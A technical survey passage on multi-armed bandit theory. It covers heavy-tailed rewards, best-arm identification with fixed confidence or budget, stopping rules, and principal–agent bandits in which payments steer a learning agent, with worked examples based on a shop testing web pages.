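With either width, the three-event argument for UCB1 works almost unchanged. For the truncated mean, Bubeck and colleagues bound the regret from each worse arm by 8(4u/Δᵢ)^(1/ε)·ln n + 5Δᵢ. When the variance is finite, the regret is therefore of the same order as with sub-Gaussian rewards, (ln n)/Δᵢ. When the variance is infinite, regret grows faster as the gap shrinks, and no consistent rule can avoid this. In the hard case from their lower bound, with ε = 1/2 and a gap of 0.1, one arm gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8%, the other gives 25 with probability 0.4%, and both otherwise give 0.

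### When the moment bound is unknown too

Genalti and Metelli (2026) proved in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that not knowing u creates a trade-off between regret on a fixed problem and regret in the worst case. Let A(n) be the growth of regret on a fixed problem and B(n) its growth in the worst case, after scaling for u. When the variance is finite, A(n)·B(n)² must be at least of order n². An algorithm with nearly logarithmic regret on every fixed problem must therefore have nearly linear regret in the worst case. The two growth rates are equal at n^(2/3), compared with a worst case of about √n when u is known. Explore-then-commit achieves this n^(2/3) rate up to logarithmic factors with median-of-means estimates, which do not use u. If ε is also unknown, regret can still grow more slowly than n for each fixed ε, but no algorithm achieves this uniformly over all ε.

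A run of low rewards may come from a poor arm or from an excellent one whose rare large rewards have not yet appeared. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives a condition on the best arm that limits this ambiguity. The part of the mean contributed by any set of rewards with a small probability p must be at most a constant times √p times the spread of the remaining rewards. After about 1/p plays, a missing contribution of this size is comparable to the ordinary sampling error, so a margin based on the observed spread can cover it. All distributions that are symmetric about a finite mean satisfy the condition with the same constants. The example of visitors who spend either 0 or 1,000 violates it if p may be as large as 1 in 1,000, because the rewards have no spread when the big spenders are left out.

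Do and Nguyen's rule sets aside the rewards that deviate most from a preliminary median. It achieves logarithmic regret whenever the best arm satisfies the condition and the other arms have finite means. But the learner must know the constants in the condition, and the proven limit on plays of a worse arm includes a term of at least 16 million × (σᵢ²/Δᵢ²) ln n. Although the result identifies the problems on which adaptation is possible, this limit is far too large for planning an experiment.

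### Learned estimators

Recommendation systems often estimate rewards with a trained model instead of an average. In *A UCB Bandit Algorithm for General ML-Based Estimators*, Liu, Bao and Song (2026) propose adding a margin to any such model's predictions. They fit a curve of the form C·m^(−r) to the model's mean squared error after m training examples, and use r to set the margin. Their logarithmic or polylogarithmic regret bound assumes that the chance of an error of at least ε falls like exp(−c·mʳε²) for some constant c.

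A learning curve does not establish that large errors are exponentially unlikely. An estimator that is exactly right with probability 1 − 1/m and off by 1 otherwise has a mean squared error of 1/m, but its chance of being off by 1 is also 1/m, which is not exponentially small in m. As with heavy-tailed rewards, the mean squared error alone justifies only a Chebyshev-type width. A curve fitted to validation data is also weak evidence about a model trained on examples that the bandit algorithm selected.

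The margin in the experiments, a constant times √((ln t)^(1/r)/m), matches the assumed tail only for r = 1. For smaller r, it eventually shrinks faster than the assumption allows. In a simulation with 1,000 users, 100 items and 33,333 rounds, the new method's regret was 42,156 with r = 0.5, compared with 48,006 for the better of two settings of LinUCB, a linear bandit algorithm. The comparison favoured the new method because LinUCB was given only half of the features that determined the ratings and did not share what it learned between users. The fitted value of r was also unstable, at 0.27 for the whole learning curve and 0.97 for its last fifth.

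## Stopping and naming the best arm with a guaranteed error rate

Regret measures the losses of a learner that keeps choosing until the horizon. A shop that will keep one page and delete the other nine must instead decide when it has seen enough visitors. In the fixed-confidence setting, the learner picks arms, decides when to stop, and then names one arm as the best. The chance that it names a wrong arm must be at most δ on every problem with a unique best arm, and the aim is to stop after as few plays as possible. Rewards are again between 0 and 1, with σ = 1/2.

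### Successive elimination

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, trace elimination strategies to a 1964 paper by Paulson. The version of Even-Dar and colleagues works in rounds:

- Play every surviving arm once. After s rounds, all survivors have s plays and the same confidence width w.
- Drop every arm whose upper limit is no higher than another arm's lower limit. This happens when its average trails the highest average by at least 2w.
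- Stop when one arm is left, and name it.

Suppose every interval contains its arm's true mean at every sample size. The algorithm would remove the best arm, arm 1, only if some worse arm i had μ̂ᵢ − w ≥ μ̂₁ + w. But μ̂ᵢ − w ≤ μᵢ < μ₁ ≤ μ̂₁ + w, so this never happens. The algorithm can therefore remove the best arm only in runs where some interval misses its arm's true mean, and a time-uniform width keeps the probability of such runs to at most δ.

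Even-Dar and colleagues use w = √(ln(cKs²/δ)/s). By Hoeffding's inequality, a given arm's interval after s samples misses the arm's true mean with probability at most 2δ/(cKs²). For c = 4, these probabilities sum to less than δ/K over all s for each arm, and so to less than δ over all K arms.

The same intervals limit the number of plays. When they all hold, μ̂₁ − μ̂ᵢ is at least Δᵢ − 2w, so the algorithm drops arm i by the time 4w has shrunk to Δᵢ. This requires

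s ≥ (16/Δᵢ²)·ln(cKs²/δ),

which is of order ln(K/δ)/Δᵢ², apart from an extra ln(1/Δᵢ) that comes from the s² inside the logarithm. The best arm gets as many plays as its last surviving rival.

For ten pages and δ = 0.05, this width is very conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of 2(δ/(cKs²))² and the proof requires only 2δ/(cKs²). If every average equals its true mean, the shop drops the worse pages when w falls to 0.05, after about 10,000 visitors to each page.

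The normal-mixture width with ρ = 1 and a failure probability of δ/K = 0.005 per page does much better. It falls to 0.05 after 1,811 plays per page and to 0.025 after 7,826. A typical run therefore takes about 18,100 visitors, and with probability at least 95% the shop names the right page within 78,260. An equal split planned for a known gap of 0.1 took 11,990 visitors. The shop's 10,000 visitors are too few for either method.

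Elimination saves no visitors over equal sampling here because all nine rival pages have the same gap, so the algorithm drops them at about the same time. If one rival instead had a click rate of 45% and the other eight had 25%, the algorithm would drop the eight weak pages after 177 visitors each, and the typical total would fall to about 5,000 visitors.

### LUCB

Elimination plays the best arm as often as its closest rival. *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012) presents LUCB, which never drops an arm but is more selective about which arms it plays. In each round it plays the arm with the highest average and, among all the others, the arm with the highest upper limit. It stops when the first arm's lower limit is above the second's upper limit, and names the first arm as the best.

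LUCB names an arm only when that arm's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other arm. If the named arm is not the best, then either its true mean is below its lower limit or the best arm's true mean is above its upper limit. With any time-uniform width, the probability of error is therefore at most δ, and the rule for choosing which arm to sample affects only how long the experiment takes.

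The table gives typical totals for δ = 0.05, again assuming that averages equal true means. The last three rows use the normal-mixture width with ρ = 1.

| Rule | Nine rivals at 45% | One rival at 45%, eight at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split planned for a known gap of 0.1 | 11,990 | 11,990 |
| Equal sampling until the intervals separate | 18,100 | 18,100 |
| Successive elimination | 18,100 | 5,000 |
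| LUCB | 14,300 | 4,100 |

With nine equal rivals, LUCB plays the best page in every round and spreads its other plays over the rivals. It stops after about 7,130 plays of the best page and 790 of each rival. Since every comparison involves the best page, a precise estimate of its click rate reduces the number of plays each rival needs. The published width, √(ln(5Kt⁴/(4δ))/(2s)) in round t, comes from a plain union bound and would raise the total from about 14,200 plays to about 76,000.

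All these rules run forever if two pages are exactly tied for best. LUCB therefore uses a tolerance ε and stops once the rival's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by less than ε. The page it names is then within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

### The fewest plays that suffice

Kaufmann and colleagues proved a lower bound by comparing two shops, as in the proof of the Lai–Robbins limit. In the second shop, a worse page i is slightly better than page 1. A learner that meets the error limit in both shops names page 1 with probability at least 1 − δ in the first and at most δ in the second, so it must collect enough data to tell them apart. For δ up to 0.15, this gives

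E[Nᵢ] ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ))/Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the same divergence as in the Lai–Robbins limit. The best page needs a similar number of plays, because a third shop could have a slightly lower click rate than 45% on that page alone. At δ = 0.05 the bound is about 106 visitors per page, or 1,060 in total.

Changing one page at a time is not the hardest test. If the best page's rate is really a little lower than it looks and a rival's a little higher, the order can reverse with two small changes. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, consider all such alternatives at once. Let pₐ be the share of plays that goes to arm a. The expected number of plays is at least T*·kl(δ, 1 − δ), where

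1/T* = max over p of [min over alternatives of Σₐ pₐ·d(μₐ, μ′ₐ)].

An alternative is any set of means μ′ with a different best arm. The divergence between reward distributions with the two means is d. The factor kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the divergence between distributions of 0-or-1 rewards with means δ and 1 − δ, and it is close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small.

For normal rewards and K − 1 rivals with the same gap, the solution is T* = (2σ²/Δ²)·(1 + √(K − 1))². With σ = 1/2, this is 800 for the ten pages, so at δ = 0.05 the shop needs at least 2,120 visitors on average. The best page should get a quarter of them and each rival a twelfth. Equal sampling raises T* only to 1,000. In the example with eight weak pages, T* is 247, while equal sampling still gives 1,000. Adaptive sampling therefore helps much more when most rivals are poor than when all are equally close to the best page.

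The ideal shares depend on the unknown means. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, computes them from the current averages and plays the arm that is furthest behind its target. An early mistake could starve a good arm, so the algorithm also plays any arm with fewer than about √t plays after t rounds. To decide when to stop, it compares the leader a with each other arm b by a likelihood ratio. For normal rewards, the logarithm of this ratio is

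Z = (Nₐ·N_b/(Nₐ + N_b))·(μ̂ₐ − μ̂_b)²/(2σ²).

The algorithm stops when Z exceeds a threshold for every rival. For 0-or-1 rewards, the threshold ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) keeps the probability of naming the wrong arm at or below δ under any sampling rule.

As the averages and shares settle, the smallest Z approaches t/T*, so the algorithm stops when t is about T* times the threshold. As δ goes to 0, ln(1/δ) outgrows the other terms in the threshold, so the expected number of plays divided by ln(1/δ) tends to T*, the lowest possible value.

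At δ = 0.05 those other terms dominate. The threshold is about 15.3 when the algorithm stops, while the corresponding term in the lower bound is only 2.65. If clicks are treated as normally distributed, the algorithm typically needs about 12,200 visitors, nearly six times the lower bound and only slightly fewer than LUCB. Even at δ = 10⁻²⁰ the total is 30% above the lower bound.

### Runs that stop late or never

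A rule that stops quickly in typical runs may still continue for a very long time in others. If successive elimination drops the best page in the running example, nine pages with identical click rates remain. No amount of data will separate them, so the algorithm runs forever unless more confidence intervals miss the true rates. The chance of running forever is at most 5%, but if it is above zero, the expected number of plays is infinite.

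Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing the Loose Brake*, simulated 1,000 runs of successive elimination with δ = 0.01 on three arms with means of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 and normal noise with σ = 1. They cut off any run still going at 30,000 plays, and every run they cut off had already dropped the best arm. They also proved that there is a positive probability that a run never stops, though their lower bound on it, of order δ¹¹⁸, is far below the share of runs they cut off.

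LUCB can recover from an early mistake because it keeps every arm. Let H be the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all arms, where the best arm's gap is its distance to the second best. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proved that once T is at least 146·H·ln(H/δ), the chance that LUCB is still running after T rounds is at most 4δ/T². For the ten pages, the bound applies only from about 1.4 million rounds onward.

Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues constructed algorithms whose chance of running past time T falls almost exponentially in T. In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a related method. They run many independent copies of an algorithm in turn, stop when about half have finished, and name the arm that most of the finished copies chose. A few copies that never finish therefore do no harm. The drawback is that the copies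 do not share data.

### A fixed number of visitors

Many experiments have a deadline instead of an error limit. In the fixed-budget setting, the learner has B plays and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong recommendation. For the shop's equal split, the earlier bound for direct comparisons becomes 9·exp(−B/1,000), which is about 4 in 10,000 for 10,000 visitors and about 2 in 100 million for 20,000.

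Successive Rejects improves on equal sampling when the gaps differ. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases, plays all surviving arms equally in each phase, and drops the one with the lowest average. It uses no confidence widths. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the expected gap of the recommended arm is of order exp(−cB/(H ln K)), where c is a constant and H is here the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the worse arms. In the example with eight weak pages, H is about 190, whereas equal sampling has K/Δ² = 1,000 in place of H.

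The error is small only if the gaps are large enough, and a fixed-budget algorithm gives no indication of whether they are. If the shop's gap were 0.01, the error bound for 10,000 visitors would exceed 1, but the algorithm would still choose a page, whereas a fixed-confidence algorithm would keep sampling.

Stopping early saves the fixed-confidence learner plays when the two means are known and it only has to find out which arm has which. For two normal arms, Wald's sequential test then needs about (2σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) plays on average, a quarter of what a test of fixed size needs. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears when the means are unknown, because the fixed-confidence and fixed-budget settings then both require (8σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) plays as δ goes to 0. For 0-or-1 rewards, the fixed-budget setting is slightly easier.

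With more arms, a fixed-budget learner needs more plays than a fixed-confidence learner on some problems, by a logarithmic factor. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues proved that the disadvantage is never much greater, even when the arms share features. Their method splits the budget into equal parts and runs a fixed-confidence algorithm on each, starting with an extremely small δ and increasing it with each run. It stops any run that uses up its part and accepts the first answer it gets. That answer comes from nearly the strictest error limit the budget allows, even though the learner doesn't know the gaps. *Open Problem* (2023) lists the optimal error for a fixed budget as unsolved, whereas matching upper and lower bounds are known for fixed confidence.

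### Why low regret delays a reliable recommendation

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz showed that low regret limits how reliable the final recommendation can be. A lower bound by Kaufmann and colleagues shows how long a low-regret rule must run before it can name the best arm with error probability at most δ. Any learner with that guarantee must play each worse arm i at least about ln(1/(2.4δ))/Dᵢ times, where Dᵢ is the divergence between that arm's reward distribution and the best arm's. A rule that attains the Lai–Robbins limit has played that arm only about (ln n)/Dᵢ times by round n, so it cannot have enough data until n is about 1/(2.4δ).

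The required number of rounds therefore grows like 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). For an error limit of one in a million, the shop would need roughly 420,000 visitors under the rule with the lowest regret, while a rule designed only to identify the best page would need at least about 11,000. Nearly all the additional visitors see the best page, so they add almost no evidence about the other pages.

The conflict is mild for rules that explore more. Each worse page needs about 650 plays at this error limit, and UCB1, with its wider margins, plays each one that often after about 10,000 visitors. At δ = 0.05 the argument hardly restricts even the rule with the lowest regret, since 1/(2.4δ) is only 8.

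In *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, Yang, Tan and Jin (2024) combine the two aims by minimizing regret up to the moment of stopping, subject to an error limit of δ. Plays of the best arm add no regret, so the lower bound on the plays of each worse arm implies a regret of at least Σᵢ (Δᵢ/Dᵢ)·ln(1/(2.4δ)). For the ten pages and an error limit of one in a million, this is about 580 clicks. A learner that stops as early as possible would lose about 830, because it shows three quarters of its visitors a worse page. The better choice depends on whether time or clicks matter more to the shop.

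### Tighter stopping rules

At ordinary error limits, the threshold for stopping can matter more than the choice of arms. Suppose the shop samples all pages equally but applies the normal-mixture bound directly to the difference between two pages, with δ/9 for each of the nine possible rivals of the best page. The typical total falls from 18,100 visitors to about 8,600, fewer than Track-and-Stop needs with its optimal shares and proven threshold. In experiments with δ = 0.1, Garivier and Kaufmann found that elimination based on such direct comparisons performed nearly as well as Track-and-Stop. They also suggested the threshold ln((ln t + 1)/δ), with which Track-and-Stop would need only about 4,200 visitors. They had no proof that this threshold keeps the error below δ, though in simulations it still seemed stricter than necessary.

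For two normal arms with the same known variance, Kaufmann and colleagues did prove a threshold that grows only like ln ln t:

ln(1/δ) + 3 ln ln(1/δ) + (3/2)·ln ln(et/2), for δ ≤ 0.1.

How much this helps depends on δ. With a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it reduces the typical total from about 1,980 plays under Robbins's 1970 rule to 1,875. At δ = 0.001, the second term is so large that the older rule stops sooner.

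*Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) relaxes the guarantee instead. Its algorithm never stops before a minimum sample size, and its error rate is guaranteed to be at most δ only in the limit as that minimum grows, so it has no proven error rate for small samples. In return, it can use the estimated variance of the rewards without knowing their range. The number of plays is roughly proportional to the variance that the rule assumes, so this matters most for low click rates, where σ = 1/2 far overstates the noise. In the paper's simulations, the method reduced the average number of plays by up to 33% compared with existing algorithms and kept the error rate at or below δ.

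A better proof can lower the stopping threshold without weakening the guarantee. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) studies a learner that sees extra information after each choice, such as what a visitor does before deciding whether to buy. When the learner does not know how this information is distributed, the new threshold grows like ln(1/δ) instead of 2 ln(1/δ). For very small δ, this roughly halves the evidence needed to stop, and the error probability stays at or below δ for any rule for choosing arms.

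Simply lowering the threshold has no such benefit. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies a learner that chooses experiments to find which of several hypotheses is true, and multiplies the elimination threshold by a factor α below 1. The main term in the expected stopping time shrinks by the same factor, but the guaranteed error limit rises from δ to order δ^α. With δ = 0.0001 and α = 1/2, the experiment takes about half as long, but the error limit rises to order 1%. The original threshold would give the same main term with an error limit of 1%.

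## Wrong choices by a learner who is paid to pick certain arms

Suppose a brand pays the shop a fee each time it shows a page that features the brand's products. The shop still has to learn the click rates, but the page with the highest click rate may no longer earn it the most. In a principal–agent bandit, the principal (here the brand) earns its own rewards from the arms the agent (the shop) picks, so it offers a payment for each arm in each round. The agent sees the payments, picks an arm, and receives that arm's random reward plus its payment. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, describe a health-care provider that pays patients to take their medication. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, consider a firm that pays an upstream polluter to produce less.

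### The payment-adjusted gap

Let bᵢ be the payment on arm i. The simplest agent picks the arm with the largest μ̂ᵢ + bᵢ, its estimated reward plus the payment. The right choice is the arm with the largest μᵢ + bᵢ. Adding the same amount to every payment changes neither choice, because only differences between arms matter.

Let G be the lead of the right arm over the next best, in true mean plus payment. If every estimate is within G/2 of its true mean, the agent chooses correctly. For the right arm r and any other arm i,

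μ̂ᵣ + bᵣ > μᵣ + bᵣ − G/2 ≥ μᵢ + bᵢ + G/2 > μ̂ᵢ + bᵢ.

With m samples of each arm, the tail bound and the union bound limit the chance that some estimate misses by G/2 or more to 2K·exp(−mG²/(8σ²)). As before, comparing two arms directly gives a better bound. The payment is known, so it adds no noise to the comparison, and the chance that the agent prefers the wrong one of two arms is at most

exp(−mG²/(4σ²)).

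Two pages have click rates of 50% and 60%, and each is shown to 400 visitors, with σ = 1/2. The brand pays the shop to pick page 1, and payments are in units of one click. The table shows how the payment changes the shop's chance of a wrong choice.

| Payment on page 1 | Right choice | Lead G | Error bound | Actual chance (normal approximation) | Visitors per page for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
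| 0 | page 2 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 300 |
| 0.05 | page 2 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1,199 |
| 0.09 | page 2 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 29,958 |
| 0.15 | page 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1,199 |
| 0.25 | page 1 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 134 |

A payment of 0.10 makes the pages equally good, and with any payment close to that, the shop's choice is almost a guess. For a payment of 0.25, the bound on the probability of a wrong choice is 0.044 instead of 0.0001 if it requires both estimates to be within G/2 of their true values.

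When two arms are nearly tied for the agent, it is likely to pick the wrong one, but it loses only G by doing so. Its expected loss per choice is at most G·exp(−mG²/(4σ²)), which never exceeds 0.021 clicks in this example, whatever the payment. The principal can lose much more, because its own reward may differ greatly between the two arms.

The comparison is less reliable if the agent has tried one arm much more often than the other. With 760 visitors to page 1 and 40 to page 2, the error bound for a payment of 0.25 rises from 0.0001 to 0.18. A long-standing payment can cause this imbalance by keeping the agent on one arm.

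All this assumes that the agent can separate its reward from the payment. In *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (2019), the payment also changes the feedback, as when a customer who received a discount leaves a better review. The principal and the agents see only the sum of the true feedback and this change, called drift. If a discount raises ratings by 0.1 and half of an arm's plays are discounted, the arm's average rating settles 0.05 too high, and more data does not correct it. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) extends this model to infinitely many arms, with drift that grows with the payment. Its algorithms still keep both regret and total payments growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

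### A UCB agent with payments

An agent that uses UCB1 adds the payment to each arm's score and picks the largest μ̂ᵢ + bᵢ + √(2 ln t/s). If the payments never change, this is an ordinary bandit problem with true means μᵢ + bᵢ and the same noise as before. The three-event argument then gives

E[Nᵢ(n)] ≤ 8 ln n/Gᵢ² + 1 + π²/3

for every arm i other than the right one, where Gᵢ is the right arm's lead over arm i. This is a derivation from the proof of Auer and colleagues, who did not consider payments.

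A payment on one arm changes several gaps. Suppose the brand in the running example pays 0.12 per visitor for one of the nine pages with a 45% click rate. That page is now worth 0.57 per visitor and becomes the right choice. It is worth 0.12 more than each of the other eight pages with a 45% click rate, so the main term of the bound on plays of each of those pages falls from 800 ln n to 556 ln n. But it is worth only 0.02 more than the page with the 55% click rate, so the bound for that page is about 20,000 ln n.

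When payments vary by round, the right arm and its lead can change too. The three-event argument still applies within each round, so unless an average is off by more than its width, the agent picks arm i wrongly only if 2wᵢ exceeds the right arm's current lead over arm i. The averages include only rewards, so a union bound over all arms and sample sizes covers their errors whatever the payments are. The argument therefore holds even if the principal bases its payments on the agent's earlier choices.

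If the lead is at least g in every round, the agent wrongly picks arm i at most 8 ln n/g² times in expectation, plus a constant of order K. Correct picks of arm i also help limit the wrong ones, because they narrow the arm's confidence interval.

If the principal can bring the lead arbitrarily close to zero, this limit on the number of wrong choices disappears, but the total loss from them is still limited. A wrong choice of arm i after s plays loses at most 2√(2 ln n/s), since otherwise the agent would not have made it. Summed over all plays and arms, these losses are at most 4√(2Kn ln n), plus a constant if the payments are bounded. This bounds the regret that Scheid and colleagues use for their agent, which compares each choice with the largest true mean plus payment in that round.

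When payments are random, the number of wrong choices can grow much faster than ln n. Suppose the brand draws its payment for page 1 uniformly between 0 and 0.25 in each round. The shop should choose page 1 when the payment exceeds 0.10, but it uses its estimate of that threshold, μ̂₂ − μ̂₁. It chooses wrongly whenever the payment falls between the two numbers. With 400 visitors per page, they differ by about 0.028 on average, so the chance of a wrong choice is 0.028/0.25, or about 11%. Quadrupling the number of visitors halves this chance. In general, it falls like 1/√m, where m is the number of samples per page, whereas with a fixed payment it falls exponentially in m.

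### Assuming a rate for the agent's mistakes

The principal in the model of Dogan and colleagues sees which arm the agent picks but not the agent's rewards. It has to infer from these choices what the agent values, and every mistake by the agent misleads it. To cover many kinds of learner at once, Dogan and colleagues do not specify the agent's algorithm. They assume instead that the chance of a wrong choice in round t satisfies

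pₜ ≤ k√(ln(2t)/t)

for some constant k ≥ 1, from the first round t₀ ≥ 2 in which the right-hand side is below 1. Before that round, the agent may choose wrongly every time.

For k = 1, t₀ is 2 and the limit is 3.1% in round 10,000. For k = 10, t₀ is 729 and the limit in round 10,000 is still 31%. Summing over rounds, the expected number of wrong choices in n rounds is at most

t₀ + 2k√(n ln(2n)).

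With k = 1, this allows about 630 wrong choices in 10,000 rounds and 7,600 in a million. The share of wrong choices tends to zero, but far more slowly than under the c/t bound for ε-greedy without payments.

The assumption applies to every round, so a learner can make few mistakes in total and still violate it. UCB1 with fixed payments makes only a logarithmic number of mistakes, but when rewards are constant, it is certain to choose wrongly in some arbitrarily late rounds, so no value of k satisfies the assumption.

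The assumption also restricts how the principal can set the payments. Suppose two arms have normal rewards and the principal leaves a lead of only σ/(2√t) between them. By the change-of-measure argument, t rounds of data are too few to tell reliably which arm is ahead. Any learner then has at least a 15% chance of choosing wrongly in the next round, either when the first arm is ahead or when the second is. A principal that kept the arms this close would make the assumption false for every agent.

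### Checking the rate for an ε-greedy agent

Dogan and colleagues verify the assumption for one pair of algorithms. Their agent first tries every arm once. After that, in round t, it picks an arm at random with probability min(1, c/√t), and otherwise picks the arm with the largest estimated reward plus payment. The principal also explores, posting random payments to learn about the agent with a probability of order t^(w − 1/2), where w is between 0 and 1/4. In the other rounds it offers a payment only for the arm it wants the agent to pick, and adds a safety margin to that payment. The proof has three cases.

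- **Neither explores.** The agent chooses wrongly only if one of its own estimates or one of the principal's is off by at least a fixed fraction of the safety margin. The margin shrinks so slowly that the estimates become accurate before it gets too small. The agent's estimates contribute a term of order 1/t, and the principal's a term of order 1/√(t ln(2t)).

- **Only the principal explores.** The agent's random picks guarantee it only about √t samples of each arm, so its estimates can be off by about t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Random payments turn this directly into a chance of a wrong choice of the same order. That is more than the assumption allows, but such rounds become rare. Weighted by their probability, they contribute a term of order t^(w − 3/4)·√(ln(2t)), which shrinks faster than 1/√t because w is below 1/4.

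- **The agent explores.** This happens with probability c/√t, and a random arm is usually wrong.

Together these terms are of order √(ln(2t)/t), as assumed. The agent's own exploration is the largest term in the long run. With c = 10, the value Dogan and colleagues use in their simulations, the agent picks an arm at random in roughly 3,900 of the first 40,000 rounds.

One step of the proof is wrong but easy to repair. To show that the agent has enough samples, Dogan and colleagues bound the probability that the number of random picks of an arm falls at least 2c²/K below its mean. They apply Hoeffding's inequality for an average, but the number of picks is a count. With five arms, c = 10 and 40,000 rounds, the mean is about 780 picks, and the probability of falling at least 40 short is about 7%. Their formula gives less than e^(−60,000,000). Requiring only half the expected number of picks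 would fix the proof, because the probability of getting fewer than half decreases exponentially in √t.

The proof also treats the agent's sample sizes as fixed in advance, which a union bound would correct. A gap that is harder to assess is that the proof uses induction over rounds, which requires a single constant k to work in every round, but does not track k.

### Truly best and empirically best arms

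Earlier work mostly rules out mistakes by the agent. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024), the agent knows its true means and always picks the arm with the largest true mean plus payment. Dogan and colleagues relax this, but they still assume that the agent picks the truly best arm with a probability that tends to 1.

Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, apply the same kind of limit to a different event, the agent's departure from the arm with the largest empirical mean plus payment. The agent departs with probability at most c₀√(ln(2t)/t). Otherwise it chooses that arm, even if its estimates are wrong. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, had already studied a version without departures. In their version, short-term players arrive one at a time and choose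 the arm with the best average so far unless a controller compensates them for trying another.

The two events are related by the G/2 argument. In any round with a lead of G,

P(wrong choice) ≤ P(departure from the empirically best arm) + P(some estimate is off by at least G/2).

Liu and Ratliff limit only the first term on the right. The second can stay large forever, as it does under the greedy rule.

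In their example, two arms succeed 10% and 90% of the time, and the agent starts with estimates of 0 for both. In the first round, the principal pays the agent to play the worse arm. With probability 0.1 that play succeeds, and the estimates become 1 and 0. The principal then offers a payment of n⁻¹⁰ on the better arm in every round. The worse arm's average never falls below 1/n, so the agent never switches, and over 10,000 rounds it loses about 8,000 in reward. The agent always plays its empirically best arm, yet its chance of a wrong choice is at least 10% in every later round. With k = 1, this exceeds the limit of Dogan and colleagues from about round 730, and a larger k only delays this.

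A principal that faces such an agent has to pay for enough plays of neglected arms to keep the agent's estimates accurate, rather than wait for it to learn. Liu and Ratliff consider this agent more realistic for settings such as online shopping, where few buyers plan experiments to discover their tastes. They also object that the verification by Dogan and colleagues requires the principal and the agent to run particular algorithms with particular parameters, which neither can usually impose on the other.

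Formally, the model of Liu and Ratliff includes the other model as a special case. If every reward equals its true mean and the initial estimates are correct, the empirically best arm is always the truly best one. The principal never sees the agent's rewards, so it cannot distinguish this noiseless agent from one that has learned its true means.

The no-regret agent of Scheid and colleagues is a third kind of learner. As Liu and Ratliff restate the condition, the agent's regret over any stretch of t rounds must be at most Ct^κ with high probability, for some κ below 1. The principal may switch between arms during the stretch but must keep its offer for each arm fixed. The regret bound excludes the greedy agent in the example, whose regret grows in proportion to t with probability 0.1.

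| Agent model | What it limits | Wrong choices in n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* | the agent knows its true means | none |
| Dogan and colleagues | chance of not picking the truly best arm | at most t₀ + 2k√(n ln(2n)) in expectation |
| Scheid and colleagues | regret over any stretch of rounds | at most Cn^κ/g with high probability, if the amounts stay fixed and every lead is at least g |
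| Liu and Ratliff | chance of not picking the empirically best arm | can be proportional to n |

An agent might also pick a worse arm on purpose. Dogan and colleagues point out that it could act as if it valued the arms differently, so that the principal offers more in later rounds. They assume it does not, since a principal that sees only the agent's choices cannot prevent this.

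## How large a payment must be to secure the intended arm

A principal that wants a particular arm played has to make up for what the agent expects to lose by playing it. If the agent picks the arm with the largest estimated reward plus payment, the smallest payment that secures arm i is

b*ᵢ = maxⱼ μ̂ⱼ − μ̂ᵢ,

plus a tiny amount to break the tie. The principal pays nothing on the other arms. Liu and Ratliff measure the principal's regret against this amount, as the shortfall from what it would earn if it knew every b*ᵢ in every round.

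Let vᵢ be the principal's own mean reward from arm i. After making the smallest payment for arm i, the principal keeps vᵢ + μ̂ᵢ − maxⱼ μ̂ⱼ. The last term is the same for every target, so the best target is the arm with the largest joint reward, vᵢ + μ̂ᵢ. Suppose the shop's estimates of the two pages' click rates, 50% and 60%, are exact. If the brand earns 0.30 from each showing of page 1 and 0.05 from each showing of page 2, it should pay 0.10 for page 1 and keep 0.20.

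The brand, however, has to infer the shop's estimates from its choices.

### An agent that knows its own rewards

If the agent knows its true mean rewards, the smallest payment that secures an arm stays fixed, and binary search finds it quickly. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* runs one search per arm, starting from the range 0 to 1. The principal offers the midpoint of the range for the target arm. The midpoint becomes the new upper limit if the agent accepts and the new lower limit if it refuses. For page 1, the shop accepts 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 but refuses 0.0625, so the search continues between 0.0625 and 0.125.

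After log₂ n rounds, rounded up, the range is at most 1/n wide. The principal then pays the upper limit plus 1/n, which exceeds the smallest payment that secures the arm by at most 2/n per round, or 2 clicks over all n rounds. With 10,000 visitors, one search takes 14 rounds, so searches for ten pages take 140. After that, the agent always plays the arm the principal pays for. The principal can therefore run any bandit algorithm on its own reward minus the payment. With UCB, its regret is of order √(Kn ln n), or logarithmic in n when the gaps in joint reward are fixed.

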